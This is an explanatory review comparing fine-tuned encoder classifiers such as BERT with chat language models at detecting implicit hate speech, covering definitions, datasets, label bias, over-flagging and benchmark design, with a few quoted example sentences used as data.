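# Comparing Fine-Tuned Encoder Classifiers with Chat Language Models at Detecting Implicit Harmful Language

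## What implicit harmful language is and how the two kinds of model detect it

Implicit harmful language is text that conveys hostility or contempt toward a person or group without slurs or plain insults. Word filters therefore miss it, though readers often recognise it. Moderators and researchers use two kinds of software to detect it. An encoder classifier is a fairly small language model, such as BERT, trained on labelled examples to sort text into classes. A chat model is a general-purpose system, such as GPT or Claude, that follows written instructions, so a moderator can ask it whether a message is hateful. It is hard to establish which kind catches more, because the systems differ in several respects at once. Most of the research concerns hate speech in English on social media, and its findings may not carry over to other languages or to other harms, such as workplace bullying.

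### Explicit and implicit

Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, sorted abusive language along two axes: whether it targets a particular person or a whole category of people, and whether it is explicit or implicit. They compared explicit abuse to denotation, the literal meaning of a word, and implicit abuse to connotation, the associations a word has picked up. Take an invented group, the islanders. "Islanders are scum" is explicit. These are implicit:

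- a stereotype: "Islanders are lovely people, but count the till afterwards."
- a coded reference: "The ferry crowd have found our park again."
- a sarcastic remark: "An islander as treasurer. What could possibly go wrong?"
- a value-based argument for exclusion: "A school should put its children's safety first. Islander families bring trouble wherever they settle."

The school example never mentions turning anyone away. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, call this kind of text "soft hate" and analyze it as an argument. The text gives a widely shared value and a claim about the group, and the reader infers that islander families endanger the children, that schools should keep out whatever endangers children, and so that the school should keep out islanders. Su and colleagues class irony and coded language with slurs as "hard hate", so "soft hate" covers only the last of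 the four examples.

Implicit hate speech is the most studied kind of implicit harmful language. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines it as coded or indirect language that disparages people on the basis of protected characteristics such as race or gender. The paper divides it into six categories: grievance on behalf of a majority, incitement, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats. These categories covered 98.6% of the implicit hate in a sample of tweets from American hate groups and their followers.

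Researchers disagree about what separates implicit from explicit abuse. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) classes abuse as explicit if it contains slurs or profanity and implicit if it doesn't. Waseem and colleagues go by whether the meaning is plain. "All islanders should lose the vote" is therefore implicit under the first rule, because it contains no slurs or profanity, but explicit under the second, because it leaves nothing to infer. ElSherief and colleagues count such sentences as implicit, and one of their examples is a flat demand to end non-white immigration. A system can therefore do well on "implicit" test cases partly by handling sentences that state their meaning plainly without abusive words, which is presumably easier than working out who a phrase like "the ferry crowd" refers to.

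*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) sorts implicit hate by what a reader needs to judge it: the surface meaning alone, the identity of a hidden target, or context missing from the text. A reader can judge the remark about the till from its surface meaning, but needs context for the one about the treasurer, because a friend of the new treasurer might write the same words as a joke about the state of the accounts.

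People find these judgements hard too. Annotators of *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, reached a kappa of 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful and 0.51 on implicit hate. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In ElSherief and colleagues' English data, three crowd workers sorted each tweet into explicit hate, implicit hate or neither, and all three agreed on 45.6% of the tweets. Models tested on data like this are scored against the majority vote.

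### Hateful, offensive and toxic

Hateful text attacks or disparages people because of a characteristic such as race, religion or gender. Offensive text is rude or upsetting, whatever its target, and may just be swearing. "Toxic" is the vaguest of the three terms. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the moderation tool Perspective, uses it for comments rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion.

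Dataset labels do not consistently have these meanings. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six public datasets and concluded that most were incompatible because they used different definitions for equivalent concepts. They found no definitions of the classes for Jigsaw's collection of Wikipedia comments. Its instructions treat identity hate as a type of toxicity, yet 54 comments were labeled as identity hate but not as toxic.

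The same text can count as harmful under one label but not under another. *HateBERT* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2021) describes two datasets built on the same 14,100 tweets. OffensEval marks a tweet as offensive if it contains any profanity or a targeted offence, veiled or direct. AbusEval marks a tweet as abusive if it insults or offends a person or group, which excludes swearing not aimed at anyone. In the training portion, 4,400 tweets are labelled offensive and 2,749 abusive.

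Caselli and colleagues treat offensive language as the most general category and hate speech as the most specific, with abuse in between. Implicit hostility does not fit this hierarchy well, since the argument about the school is hateful without being rude. A classifier trained on labels for rudeness could leave it unflagged, which would be correct under those labels.

### How an encoder classifier reaches a label

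Software first cuts the sentence about the ferry crowd into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list (BERT's list has 30,000), and adds a marker token at the front. Each token becomes a vector, a row of numbers that encodes the token and its position. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers.

The vectors then pass through a series of layers, twelve in that version. Each layer updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the tokens in the text, both before and after it. The network computes the weights from the vectors themselves, so tokens that are more relevant to each other get more weight. After the last layer, the vector for "crowd" depends on "ferry" and "our park", and would be different in "crowd control". The front marker's vector now draws on the whole sentence, and the classifier uses it as the summary, h.

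A final layer turns h into probabilities:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a grid of weights with one row per class, and b holds one number per class, so Wh + b gives each class a raw score. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the final values are positive and sum to 1. If "harmful" gets a raw score of 1.2 and "harmless" gets 0.4, the probability of "harmful" is e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.4), or about 0.69. The system flags a sentence when this probability is above a set threshold, so it would flag this one at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. The whole computation takes 5 to 50 milliseconds, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026).

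Nearly all of the network's weights get their starting values from masked language modelling, which needs no human-labelled data. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens at random, and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. They replaced only 80% of the picked tokens with a mask marker, because the marker never appears when people later use the model. They replaced another 10% with random tokens and left the remaining 10% unchanged. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct token.

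Next, in fine-tuning, a developer puts a new W and b on top of the network and continues training on labelled examples, with the same kind of penalty applied to the class. If annotators called a text harmful and the network assigned that class a probability of 0.69, the penalty is 0.37; at 0.05 it would be 3.0. For two classes, the new layer holds only 1,538 numbers, but fine-tuning also adjusts all the weights beneath it. Fine-tuning took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour per task on a single Google AI processor.

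Four encoders come up repeatedly in this field:

- BERT is Google's 2018 original, in versions with 110 million and 340 million parameters (adjustable weights).
- RoBERTa keeps BERT's design but, as Roitman explains, trains longer on more text and drops a second exercise about whether two sentences belong together.
- HateBERT is BERT after further masked language modelling on about 1.5 million Reddit comments from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content.
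- ModernBERT, from December 2024, updates the design and can take in 8,192 tokens at once where BERT stops at 512.

The extra pretraining changes which words HateBERT predicts. When Caselli and colleagues had both models fill the gap in "Women are ___", BERT's top three words were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", and HateBERT's were three insults about intelligence. Yet only about 17% of the Reddit comments they collected contained a word from their list of offensive terms. Their main download is this word-filling model, which cannot classify anything until someone fine-tunes it. They release their fine-tuned classifiers separately.

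### How a chat model reaches a label

Unlike BERT, a chat model is pretrained to predict the next token from the tokens before it, so it learns to continue whatever text it gets. Its pretraining also uses far more text than BERT's. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good answers, and usually on human judgements about which of two answers is better. This training includes safety training, which makes the model cautious around harmful material.

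These later stages can change how readily a model flags text as abusive. Zhang (2025) found that the instruction-tuned models Flan-T5 and OPT-IML flagged too little abuse, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which developers had also tuned on human preferences, flagged too much (reported in Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*). All four models are old, and current ones may err differently.

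To classify a message with a chat model, the user writes a prompt. Su and colleagues told the model to act as a content-moderation system and listed what counts as hateful: discriminatory content, threats and slurs, and advocacy of exclusion or loss of rights. They asked it to answer "hateful" if any of these is present and "safe" otherwise, in a fixed format with no explanation. The model generates its answer token by token. At each step a softmax gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and at temperature zero, which Su and colleagues used, the software takes the most probable one. A short program extracts the label from the answer and records it. The encoder also uses a softmax, but with one entry per class instead of one per token. Users of a chat model often see only the word, with no score to set a threshold on.

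A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt includes a few labelled ones. Neither changes the model's weights. *The History of Automated Text Moderation* (2023) describes being able to refine a platform's policy very quickly through prompting as a big benefit. An encoder generally needs new labels and another round of fine-tuning when the policy changes.

The wording of the definition in the prompt can then affect how the model labels a text. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) builds definitions for prompts out of parts. One part adds that hate speech can be implicit and use irony, stereotypes or misinformation, and another exempts attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. Prompts in *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets for African languages, describe neutral text partly as text without any bad language. Under that description,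 a model could reasonably label the sentence about the ferry crowd neutral.

### Why a gap in scores has several possible causes

The two kinds of model differ most obviously in size. BERT has 110 or 340 million parameters, while the smallest chat models that Su and colleagues tested have 3 or 4 billion. They also differ in the amount and kind of text used for pretraining. The encoder is then fine-tuned on labelled examples, often thousands, that follow one dataset's rules. A zero-shot chat model gets no labelled examples from the user, though its pretraining text may well include public hate speech datasets. It is given a stated definition, whereas the encoder has only the labels to go by, which reflect whatever rule the annotators followed.

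If a chat model catches more than an encoder, any of these differences could be the reason. Su and colleagues ran their encoders as published, without further fine-tuning, but gave their chat models a prompt that named advocacy of exclusion, which comes close to describing the test cases. This is a reasonable test of what a moderator would get off the shelf, but it can't show whether encoders are inherently worse at detecting soft hate, because an encoder fine-tuned on soft hate might close much of the gap. Researchers can also fine-tune a chat model on the encoder's labels, but that removes only one of the differences.

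### Recall, precision and false positive rate

Scoring either system starts from four counts. Suppose a model judges 100 texts, of which 40 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless | 12 | 48 | 60 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the model flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, 30 of 42, or 71%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the model flags, 12 of 60, or 20%.

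If 40% of the texts in a test were harmful, a model that flagged everything would have perfect recall, but a false positive rate of 100% and a precision of 40%. Recall alone therefore doesn't show whether a model can tell harmful text from harmless text. Su and colleagues' main measure, the "Hate Success Rate", is the same as recall, and they list the lack of harmless text in their main test as a limitation.

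Precision and recall can also change a lot when only the definition changes. Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned HateBERT on the abusive labels for a collection of tweets and tested it against the offensive labels for the same collection. Precision was 0.84 and recall 0.40. When they trained on the offensive labels and tested against the abusive ones, precision was 0.55 and recall 0.70. Many of the tweets missed in the first test presumably contained only stray swearing, which counted as acceptable under the training labels.

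## Why encoders and chat models make different mistakes

Encoder classifiers tend to miss hostility that contains no abusive words, and to flag harmless remarks containing words that appeared mostly in abusive training examples. Chat models, or at least the older ones that researchers have studied most, tend to flag harmless text on sensitive subjects. Much of the encoders' pattern comes from their training labels rather than their architecture, and much of the chat models' pattern probably comes from their size and later training, though few experiments have changed one of these factors while keeping the rest fixed.

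### Word cues in the training labels

Abusive posts are rare. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive. A random sample would contain very little abuse, so dataset builders usually search for posts likely to contain it, which biases the data.

Wiegand and colleagues found a strong topic bias in a widely used set of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Many of the tweets are about women in sport, particularly as football commentators, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" are among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse. They trained FastText, a simple classifier that averages the vectors of a text's words, on these tweets and ran it on 500 new ones that mentioned football or sport. FastText flagged 70% of the new tweets as abusive, though at most 5% were.

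On held-out tweets from the original set, the same classifier had an F1 of 80.5, even though more than half of the abusive tweets contained no word from a lexicon of abusive terms. F1 combines precision and recall and reaches 100 when both are perfect. Deleting 25 topic words lowered that score by almost six points, and the classifier scored only 53 to 62 on five other datasets. One account had written 99% of the racist tweets in the original set. A classifier can therefore score high on implicit abuse by recognising a subject or one person's style.

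Classifiers trained on datasets closer to a random sample learn a different shortcut. In the two largest that Wiegand and colleagues compared, about three quarters of the abusive posts contained a known abusive word. A classifier can do well on these datasets by learning those words, and gains little from learning anything about "the ferry crowd". What it learns also carries over between the two, since FastText lost less than four points when trained on either dataset and tested on the other. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) suggests this is because many definitions of abuse include explicit attacks, whereas implicit abuse takes many forms and depends more on which topics the datasets' builders happened to sample.

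Better sampling helps only up to a point because the keywords are partly a feature of abusive language itself, as *Hidden behind the obvious* notes. The paper suggests that sampling by slurs can be justified if dataset builders include enough implicit examples. *Implicitly abusive language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, 2021) argues for splitting implicit abuse into subtypes and tackling each separately.

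Names of groups become cues in the same way. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, examined a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then

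P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

so a comment containing the word was about six times as likely to be toxic as a comment picked at random.

Dixon and colleagues then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the over-represented terms and retrained the model. They tested it on 77,000 sentences made by inserting group names into hostile and harmless templates. The chance that a toxic sentence outscored a harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960. When they added the same number of random passages instead, the chance fell to 0.946. The improvement is small, but only the training data had changed, so the original data must have caused at least part of the problem.

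Later classifiers have had the same problem. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report classifiers that label "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" nontoxic. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508, a precision of 15%. Every other detector in the comparison also did badly on this group, except a BERT classifier fine-tuned on HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators also recorded the target group and the reasons for each label.

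The experiments that trace these errors to the data did not use encoders like BERT. They used FastText, which largely ignores word order, and, in the case of Dixon and colleagues, a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words. Any model trained on labels that reward a cue will be rewarded for using it, so fine-tuned encoders should pick it up too. But the one detector that coped was an encoder, so the error is not inevitable in that architecture.

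### Missing knowledge and missing steps

To see the hostility in "The ferry crowd have found our park again", a reader has to know that islanders arrive by ferry and infer that the speaker sees them as intruders. A larger pretraining corpus is more likely to contain the first fact, and a larger model can store more of its corpus. The soft hate that Su and colleagues collected depends on unstated steps like these.

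The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, and some of it comes from studying errors. In *HatePrototypes*, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) fine-tuned BERT on two datasets of mostly explicit hate or offence, ten times each with different random seeds. They then read the texts in ElSherief and colleagues' implicit hate data that the models consistently got wrong. These included riddles with the insult in the punchline, and calls to action in neutral or even positive wording, such as "White Alabama is counting on you." That sentence is hostile only to a reader who recognises the kind of movement that uses such language. But a classifier that had learned only word cues would miss it too, so errors like these can't show which of the two explanations is right.

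Proskurina and colleagues also suggest that implicit hate needs more processing than explicit hate. They let each model stop at an earlier layer once its answer was clear enough, and report that models stopped later on implicit text. Their averages only partly support this. BERT stopped at about layer 10.5 on both implicit datasets, but at 9.8 on one explicit dataset and 10.7 on the other.

Tests of models that differ mainly in size are more informative. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) built Ettin, a family of models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, all trained on the same mix of text. Each size comes as an encoder and as a decoder, the type of model that predicts the next token and underlies chat systems. They tested the decoders on trivia questions with nothing to look up, and the encoders on MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another,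 contradicts it, or does neither.

| Parameters | Trivia questions (decoders) | MNLI (encoders) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 2.6% | 79.5% |
| 150 million | 11.2% | 89.2% |
| 1 billion | 29.3% | 91.8% |

An encoder not much bigger than the smaller BERT can make most of the inferences when it gets both sentences, but recall of facts is still improving rapidly at a billion parameters. A coded remark gives the reader only one of the two sentences, and the reader has to supply the other from memory, so small models' main weakness may be a lack of knowledge. However, neither test involves hate, and a model may have stored a fact without using it to choose a label.

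### Is masked language modelling to blame?

During pretraining, BERT learns to fill in missing words, while a chat model learns to continue text. Filling in missing words may teach a shallower grasp of meaning, which could be why encoders miss implied hostility.

Ettin allows a fairly clean comparison of encoders and decoders. At each size, the two have the same layers and training data, and differ only in their training objective (masked or next-token prediction) and attention. The encoder uses the words on both sides of each token, while the decoder uses only the earlier ones. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the encoders did better. The 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2%, compared with 88.2% for the 400-million-parameter decoder. Weller and colleagues then trained the decoders on a version of the masked objective for another 50 billion tokens, but this barely changed their MNLI results.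 A 400-million-parameter encoder still beat a 1-billion-parameter decoder adapted in this way.

The encoders' win on MNLI suggests that masked language modelling does not make models bad at seeing what a sentence implies. But MNLI does not test for implicit hate, and the decoders did much better on other tasks, including the trivia questions and Social IQA, a test of common sense about social situations. Both seem relevant to detecting coded hostility. Weller and colleagues had the encoders answer these tasks by filling in masks at the end of the input, one token at a time. Encoders are not trained to do this, so it is hard to say how much of the decoders' lead reflects knowledge and how much reflects the format.

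*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that, with 100 billion tokens, next-token pretraining followed by masked pretraining beat masked pretraining alone. Weller and colleagues reply that next-token prediction has an advantage when data is limited, because it gets a training signal from every token rather than only the masked ones. They trained the Ettin models on up to 2 trillion tokens, so this explanation seems reasonable. The dispute matters little here because the best-performing method in both studies includes masked language modelling.

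The nearest comparison on hate speech itself comes from Proskurina and colleagues, who fine-tuned BERT and OPT-125M, a small decoder, with identical settings. Both have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, with 109 million and 125 million parameters. These are their F1 scores, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes:

| Dataset | Mostly | BERT | OPT-125M |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | explicit | 77.7 | 78.6 |
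| OLID | explicit | 80.0 | 80.8 |
| Latent Hatred | implicit | 73.8 | 75.8 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) | implicit | 82.3 | 83.8 |

The decoder scored higher every time, by one or two points, and by slightly more on the implicit datasets. This is weak evidence against masked language modelling at best, because OPT is newer and was pretrained on different text. OPT is also not a chat model, since it was not trained to follow instructions. The two kinds of network perform almost alike when they have the same labels and are about the same size, so size, pretraining text and labels are more likely causes of any large gap.

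### Where each model gets its definition

An encoder never sees a written rule and has to infer one from labels. Another experiment by Proskurina and colleagues shows how badly the inferred rule can fit a different dataset. BERT fine-tuned on HateXplain scored an F1 of only about 43 on SBIC. The researchers then replaced only the final step of the classifier. They averaged the vectors of 500 hateful and 500 harmless texts from SBIC, and gave each new text the class of the nearer average. F1 rose to 71. The network's vectors must already have separated the two classes fairly well, and the old final layer had put the boundary in the wrong place. OPT improved in the same way, from 47 to 67. On Latent Hatred, however, the same change raised BERT's F1 only from 58 to 61, so a misplaced boundary can't explain all the errors.

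A user can write the rule into a chat model's prompt, but the model's habits from training also affect its answers. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how far a definition can override those habits. It used 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship, and asked models whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Adding definitions of the two uses brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the judgement of annotators from those communities, but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse.

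The models' explanations changed more consistently than their decisions. The explanations began to use many words from the supplied definitions, and terms about reclaiming appeared even in explanations of why a use was derogatory. ShieldGemma, a moderation model built on Gemma 2, outputs a probability that a text breaks a written policy. When Chance and Chang added to the policy that reclaimed language is allowed, this probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so part of the gain came from the model becoming more lenient toward both.

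Reclaimed slurs are almost the reverse of implicit hate, since the words look hostile but the meaning may be friendly. The result is still a reason to doubt that adding "hate speech can be implicit" to a prompt will make a model detect implicit hate speech.

### Over-flagging and confidence in older chat models

The fullest early study of chat models' habits on implicit hate is *Don't Go To Extremes*, by Zhang, He and colleagues (2024). They tested Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all long out of date, on Latent Hatred, SBIC and ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about groups. They removed texts with profanity and kept equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones: 1,200 texts from each of the first two datasets and 260 from ToxiGen. Each prompt included six worked examples and took one of five forms:

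- a plain yes-or-no question
- a choice between A (yes) and B (no)
- a blank to fill with "hateful" or "neutral"
- yes or no, followed by an explanation
- yes or no, followed by the target of the statement

Zhang and colleagues called a model over-sensitive if its recall exceeded its precision, which happens exactly when it flags more texts than there are hateful ones. Because half the texts were harmless, the false positive rate can be calculated from their figures as recall × (1 − precision) / precision. The table shows this rate for two of the prompts, with the fill-in-the-blank result first and the explanation result second.

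| | Latent Hatred | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25%, 26% | 8%, 10% | 0%, 0% |
| Llama 2 | 63%, 33% | 41%, 26% | 18%, 6% |
| Mixtral | 99%, 51% | 76%, 23% | 22%, 8% |

Llama 2 and Mixtral flagged far too many harmless texts in the first two datasets. GPT-3.5 was much better balanced, but in Latent Hatred it still flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts and missed 24% to 37% of the hateful ones, depending on the prompt. Even the best of the three models therefore often failed to detect implied hostility.

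No prompt was best in every case. Asking for an explanation helped Llama 2 and Mixtral a great deal, surprisingly, since the explanation came after the answer and can't have informed it. The explanations in the worked examples may have informed the answers instead. With the A-or-B prompt, Mixtral flagged every text in SBIC but only 16% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen.

The over-flagging largely disappeared on ToxiGen. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences in the harmless texts. In Latent Hatred and SBIC, these often mention a vulnerable group alongside an alarming subject, as in "vandals target black women Maryland home", which describes a news event. A harmless text in ToxiGen might mention Muslims migrating in the 19th century, or someone's relief at confiding in a friend. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for example by swapping the group in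 otherwise identical sentences. Some of the apparent errors on Latent Hatred may also be disputed labels, given how often its annotators disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They measured confidence in three ways: the percentage the model stated with its answer, the share of repeated runs that agreed, and the probability of the answer token. Each measure stayed in a narrow band however hard the dataset was. The stated percentages clustered around 70% to 80%, but the worked examples in the prompt carried percentages averaging 73%, so the models may just have imitated the examples. Mixtral's token probabilities on Latent Hatred mostly lay between 50% and 70%, close to its accuracy of 61%. They were also low on ToxiGen, where Mixtral was usually right, so the match on Latent Hatred is weak evidence of good calibration,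 meaning that confidence matches accuracy.

For a moderator, it matters more whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. On Latent Hatred, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 64% to 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For stated confidence percentages, the figure was 50% to 58%. Discarding low-confidence flags would therefore have removed many correct ones along with the false alarms. The study didn't include an encoder, so it can't show whether encoders' scores are more trustworthy.

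Newer models flag harmless text less often. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 30,000 harmless comments from news sites. Commercial models had lower false positive rates than open ones, and within each group larger models generally had lower rates than smaller ones. Every model flagged harmless comments more often if they contained offensive terms, so word cues affect chat models as well as encoders. But across this dataset and two others, about half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no such terms.

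Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of topic directly by putting a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments. Compared with a neutral introduction, one that mentioned Republicans raised the false positive rate by 1.2 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and by 0.2 for GPT-4 Turbo. Topic therefore influences the label, but merely mentioning it accounts for few of the false positives. The newest models in this study date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models over-flag.

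### Who is speaking

A chat model's label can also depend on who appears to have written the text. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) had four chat models label 3,000 sentences, 600 of them hateful. They then put an opening such as "The Indian person said" before each sentence, or rewrote it in a dialect, and counted how often the label changed. They tested five identities: African-American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean.

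Naming the speaker's group changed about 2% of GPT-4 Turbo's labels, 3% to 4% of Llama 3 70B's, 10% to 13% of GPT-3.5's, and 12% to 24% of Llama 3 8B's. Some of these changes may come from turning the sentence into a quotation, because Malik and colleagues had no version that quoted an unspecified speaker. But quotation can't explain the differences between groups, because the wording was otherwise the same. Llama 3 8B changed 24% of its labels when the speaker was African-American and 12% when the speaker was Singaporean.

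Dialect had a larger effect on three of the four models, changing 8% to 11% of GPT-4 Turbo's labels and 20% to 23% of GPT-3.5's. These figures are less reliable because Llama 3 8B wrote the dialect versions and sometimes altered the content. In one published example, the "British" version changed a wish to shoot some children into the opinion that a good bashing would sort them out. A model that labelled only the original hateful may have been responding to the milder threat rather than to the dialect. The paper also has contradictory statements about whether harmless or hateful labels changed more often, so it doesn't show whether identity cues lead mainly to false alarms or to misses.

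Not every change of label is a mistake. "An islander as treasurer. What could possibly go wrong?" means something different if an islander says it, and the annotators in Chance and Chang's data judged each slur assuming that the author belonged to the group. Malik and colleagues counted changes without asking people to relabel the sentences with the speaker named, so their figures include any changes that a human reader would also have made.

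## Choosing test cases that show the difference

A classifier that has learned only word cues will flag "Islanders are scum", and so will a model that understands the sentence. A test that tells the two apart needs reliably labelled cases on which they would give different answers. Researchers have collected cases from social media, generated them with language models and written them by hand. Real posts test a model on language that people use, while constructed cases are better for finding out why it fails.

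### Posts from social media

ElSherief and colleagues published the Implicit Hate Corpus in *Latent Hatred*. They started with 4.7 million tweets from the timelines of prominent American hate groups between 2015 and 2017. They kept tweets containing words typical of each group's ideology, then removed any that an older classifier, HateSonar, classified as offensive or that contained listed slurs or swearwords. Crowd workers labelled 4,909 of the remaining tweets as implicit hate, 933 as explicit hate and 13,291 as neither. In one tweet labelled implicit hate, the writer says it is no accident that the best places to live have white majorities.

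The harmless tweets come from the same timelines, so a model gains little from just recognising hate groups' favourite subjects. However, to enlarge three rare categories, ElSherief and colleagues trained BERT on their first labels and looked for more tweets that it assigned to those categories. They warn that these tweets may be easier to classify than the rest. The tweets may be especially easy for BERT, which would matter when comparing it with a chat model.

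*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Social Bias Inference Corpus of 44,671 posts. About 16,000 come from Reddit, mostly from forums for offensive jokes; 17,000 come from earlier collections of abusive tweets; and 12,000 come from hate sites and banned forums. Three crowd workers per post judged whether it could offend anyone. If it could, and it targeted a group, they also wrote what it implied about that group. One mild example says that employers shouldn't lower their standards to hire more women, which implies that women are less qualified.

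The written implications are useful because they state what a model would have to infer. But the main label is offensiveness, which covers crude insults to one person, so anyone testing for implicit hate has to pick out the posts that target a group without abusive words. A model can also guess the label from a post's format, since 31% of the posts, as ElSherief and colleagues note, are questions that set up a mean joke.

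These collections also overlap. The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains 11,864 tweets from a 2018 dataset by Founta and colleagues that is often used to train encoders, and the Implicit Hate Corpus includes some posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus. An encoder may therefore have trained on some of its test cases unless the duplicates were removed.

### Statements written by a language model

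*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen et al., 2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Each prompt listed five sentences about one group, either all hostile or all harmless, and GPT-3 added another of the same kind. About 98% of the statements contain no profanity or slurs. One hostile statement describes a group as bred for sport and entertainment and good for little else.

Half of ToxiGen's prompts for each group were hostile, so a group's name barely predicts the intended label. This removes the cue that Dixon and colleagues found in Wikipedia comments. But each statement takes the label of its prompt, whether or not it fits. When crowd workers rated 8,960 of the statements, they judged only about 60% of those from hostile prompts to be toxic, compared with 8% of those from harmless prompts. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which relabelled part of ToxiGen, calls the dataset's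 labels "particularly noisy" for this reason.

The human ratings are a better basis for a test, but researchers turn them into labels in different ways. Workers gave each statement two harm ratings from 1 to 5, one as if a person had written it and one as if an AI had. Hartvigsen and colleagues took the higher rating and labeled the statement toxic if that rating was above 3 and ambiguous if it was exactly 3. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) counts a statement as hateful if its two ratings add up to more than 5.5. A statement with two ratings of 3 is therefore ambiguous under the first rule and hateful under the second.

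### Functional tests

A functional test checks one specific ability with cases written for that purpose. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose 29 such abilities, or functionalities, for *HateCheck* after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen cover kinds of hate, such as threats or hate phrased as a question. The other 11 cover harmless text that resembles hate, such as a sentence that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Most of the 3,728 cases come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups. In one case of implicit derogation, the speaker would rather die than date a member of the group.

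Röttger and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, one fine-tuned on 24,783 tweets from Davidson and colleagues (2017) and one on 99,996 tweets from Founta and colleagues (2018). The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some functionalities.

| Cases | Correct label | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open expression of strong dislike | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 |
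| Implicit derogation | hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 |
| Hate using a slur | hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Neutral statement naming a group | harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 |
| Denial of a hateful statement | harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 |
| Swearing without a hateful target | harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Both models did worse on implicit derogation than on openly expressed dislike, but their biggest failures were on harmless text. Their results on neutral statements differed widely, although they had the same architecture and scored almost the same on held-out tweets from their own datasets. This difference probably comes from the training data.

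These are old results, and current chat models do far better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four of them on HateCheck in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, was between 95% and 97%.

A high score on HateCheck is weak evidence that a model can detect implicit hate. Only 140 of its cases test implicit derogation, and they appear to be 20 sentences repeated for seven groups. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful. They also left out anything that needs context beyond the text, partly for practical reasons and partly because most detection models judge single texts. They note that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. HateCheck scores would be little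 help in predicting how a model handles a sentence like "The ferry crowd have found our park again."

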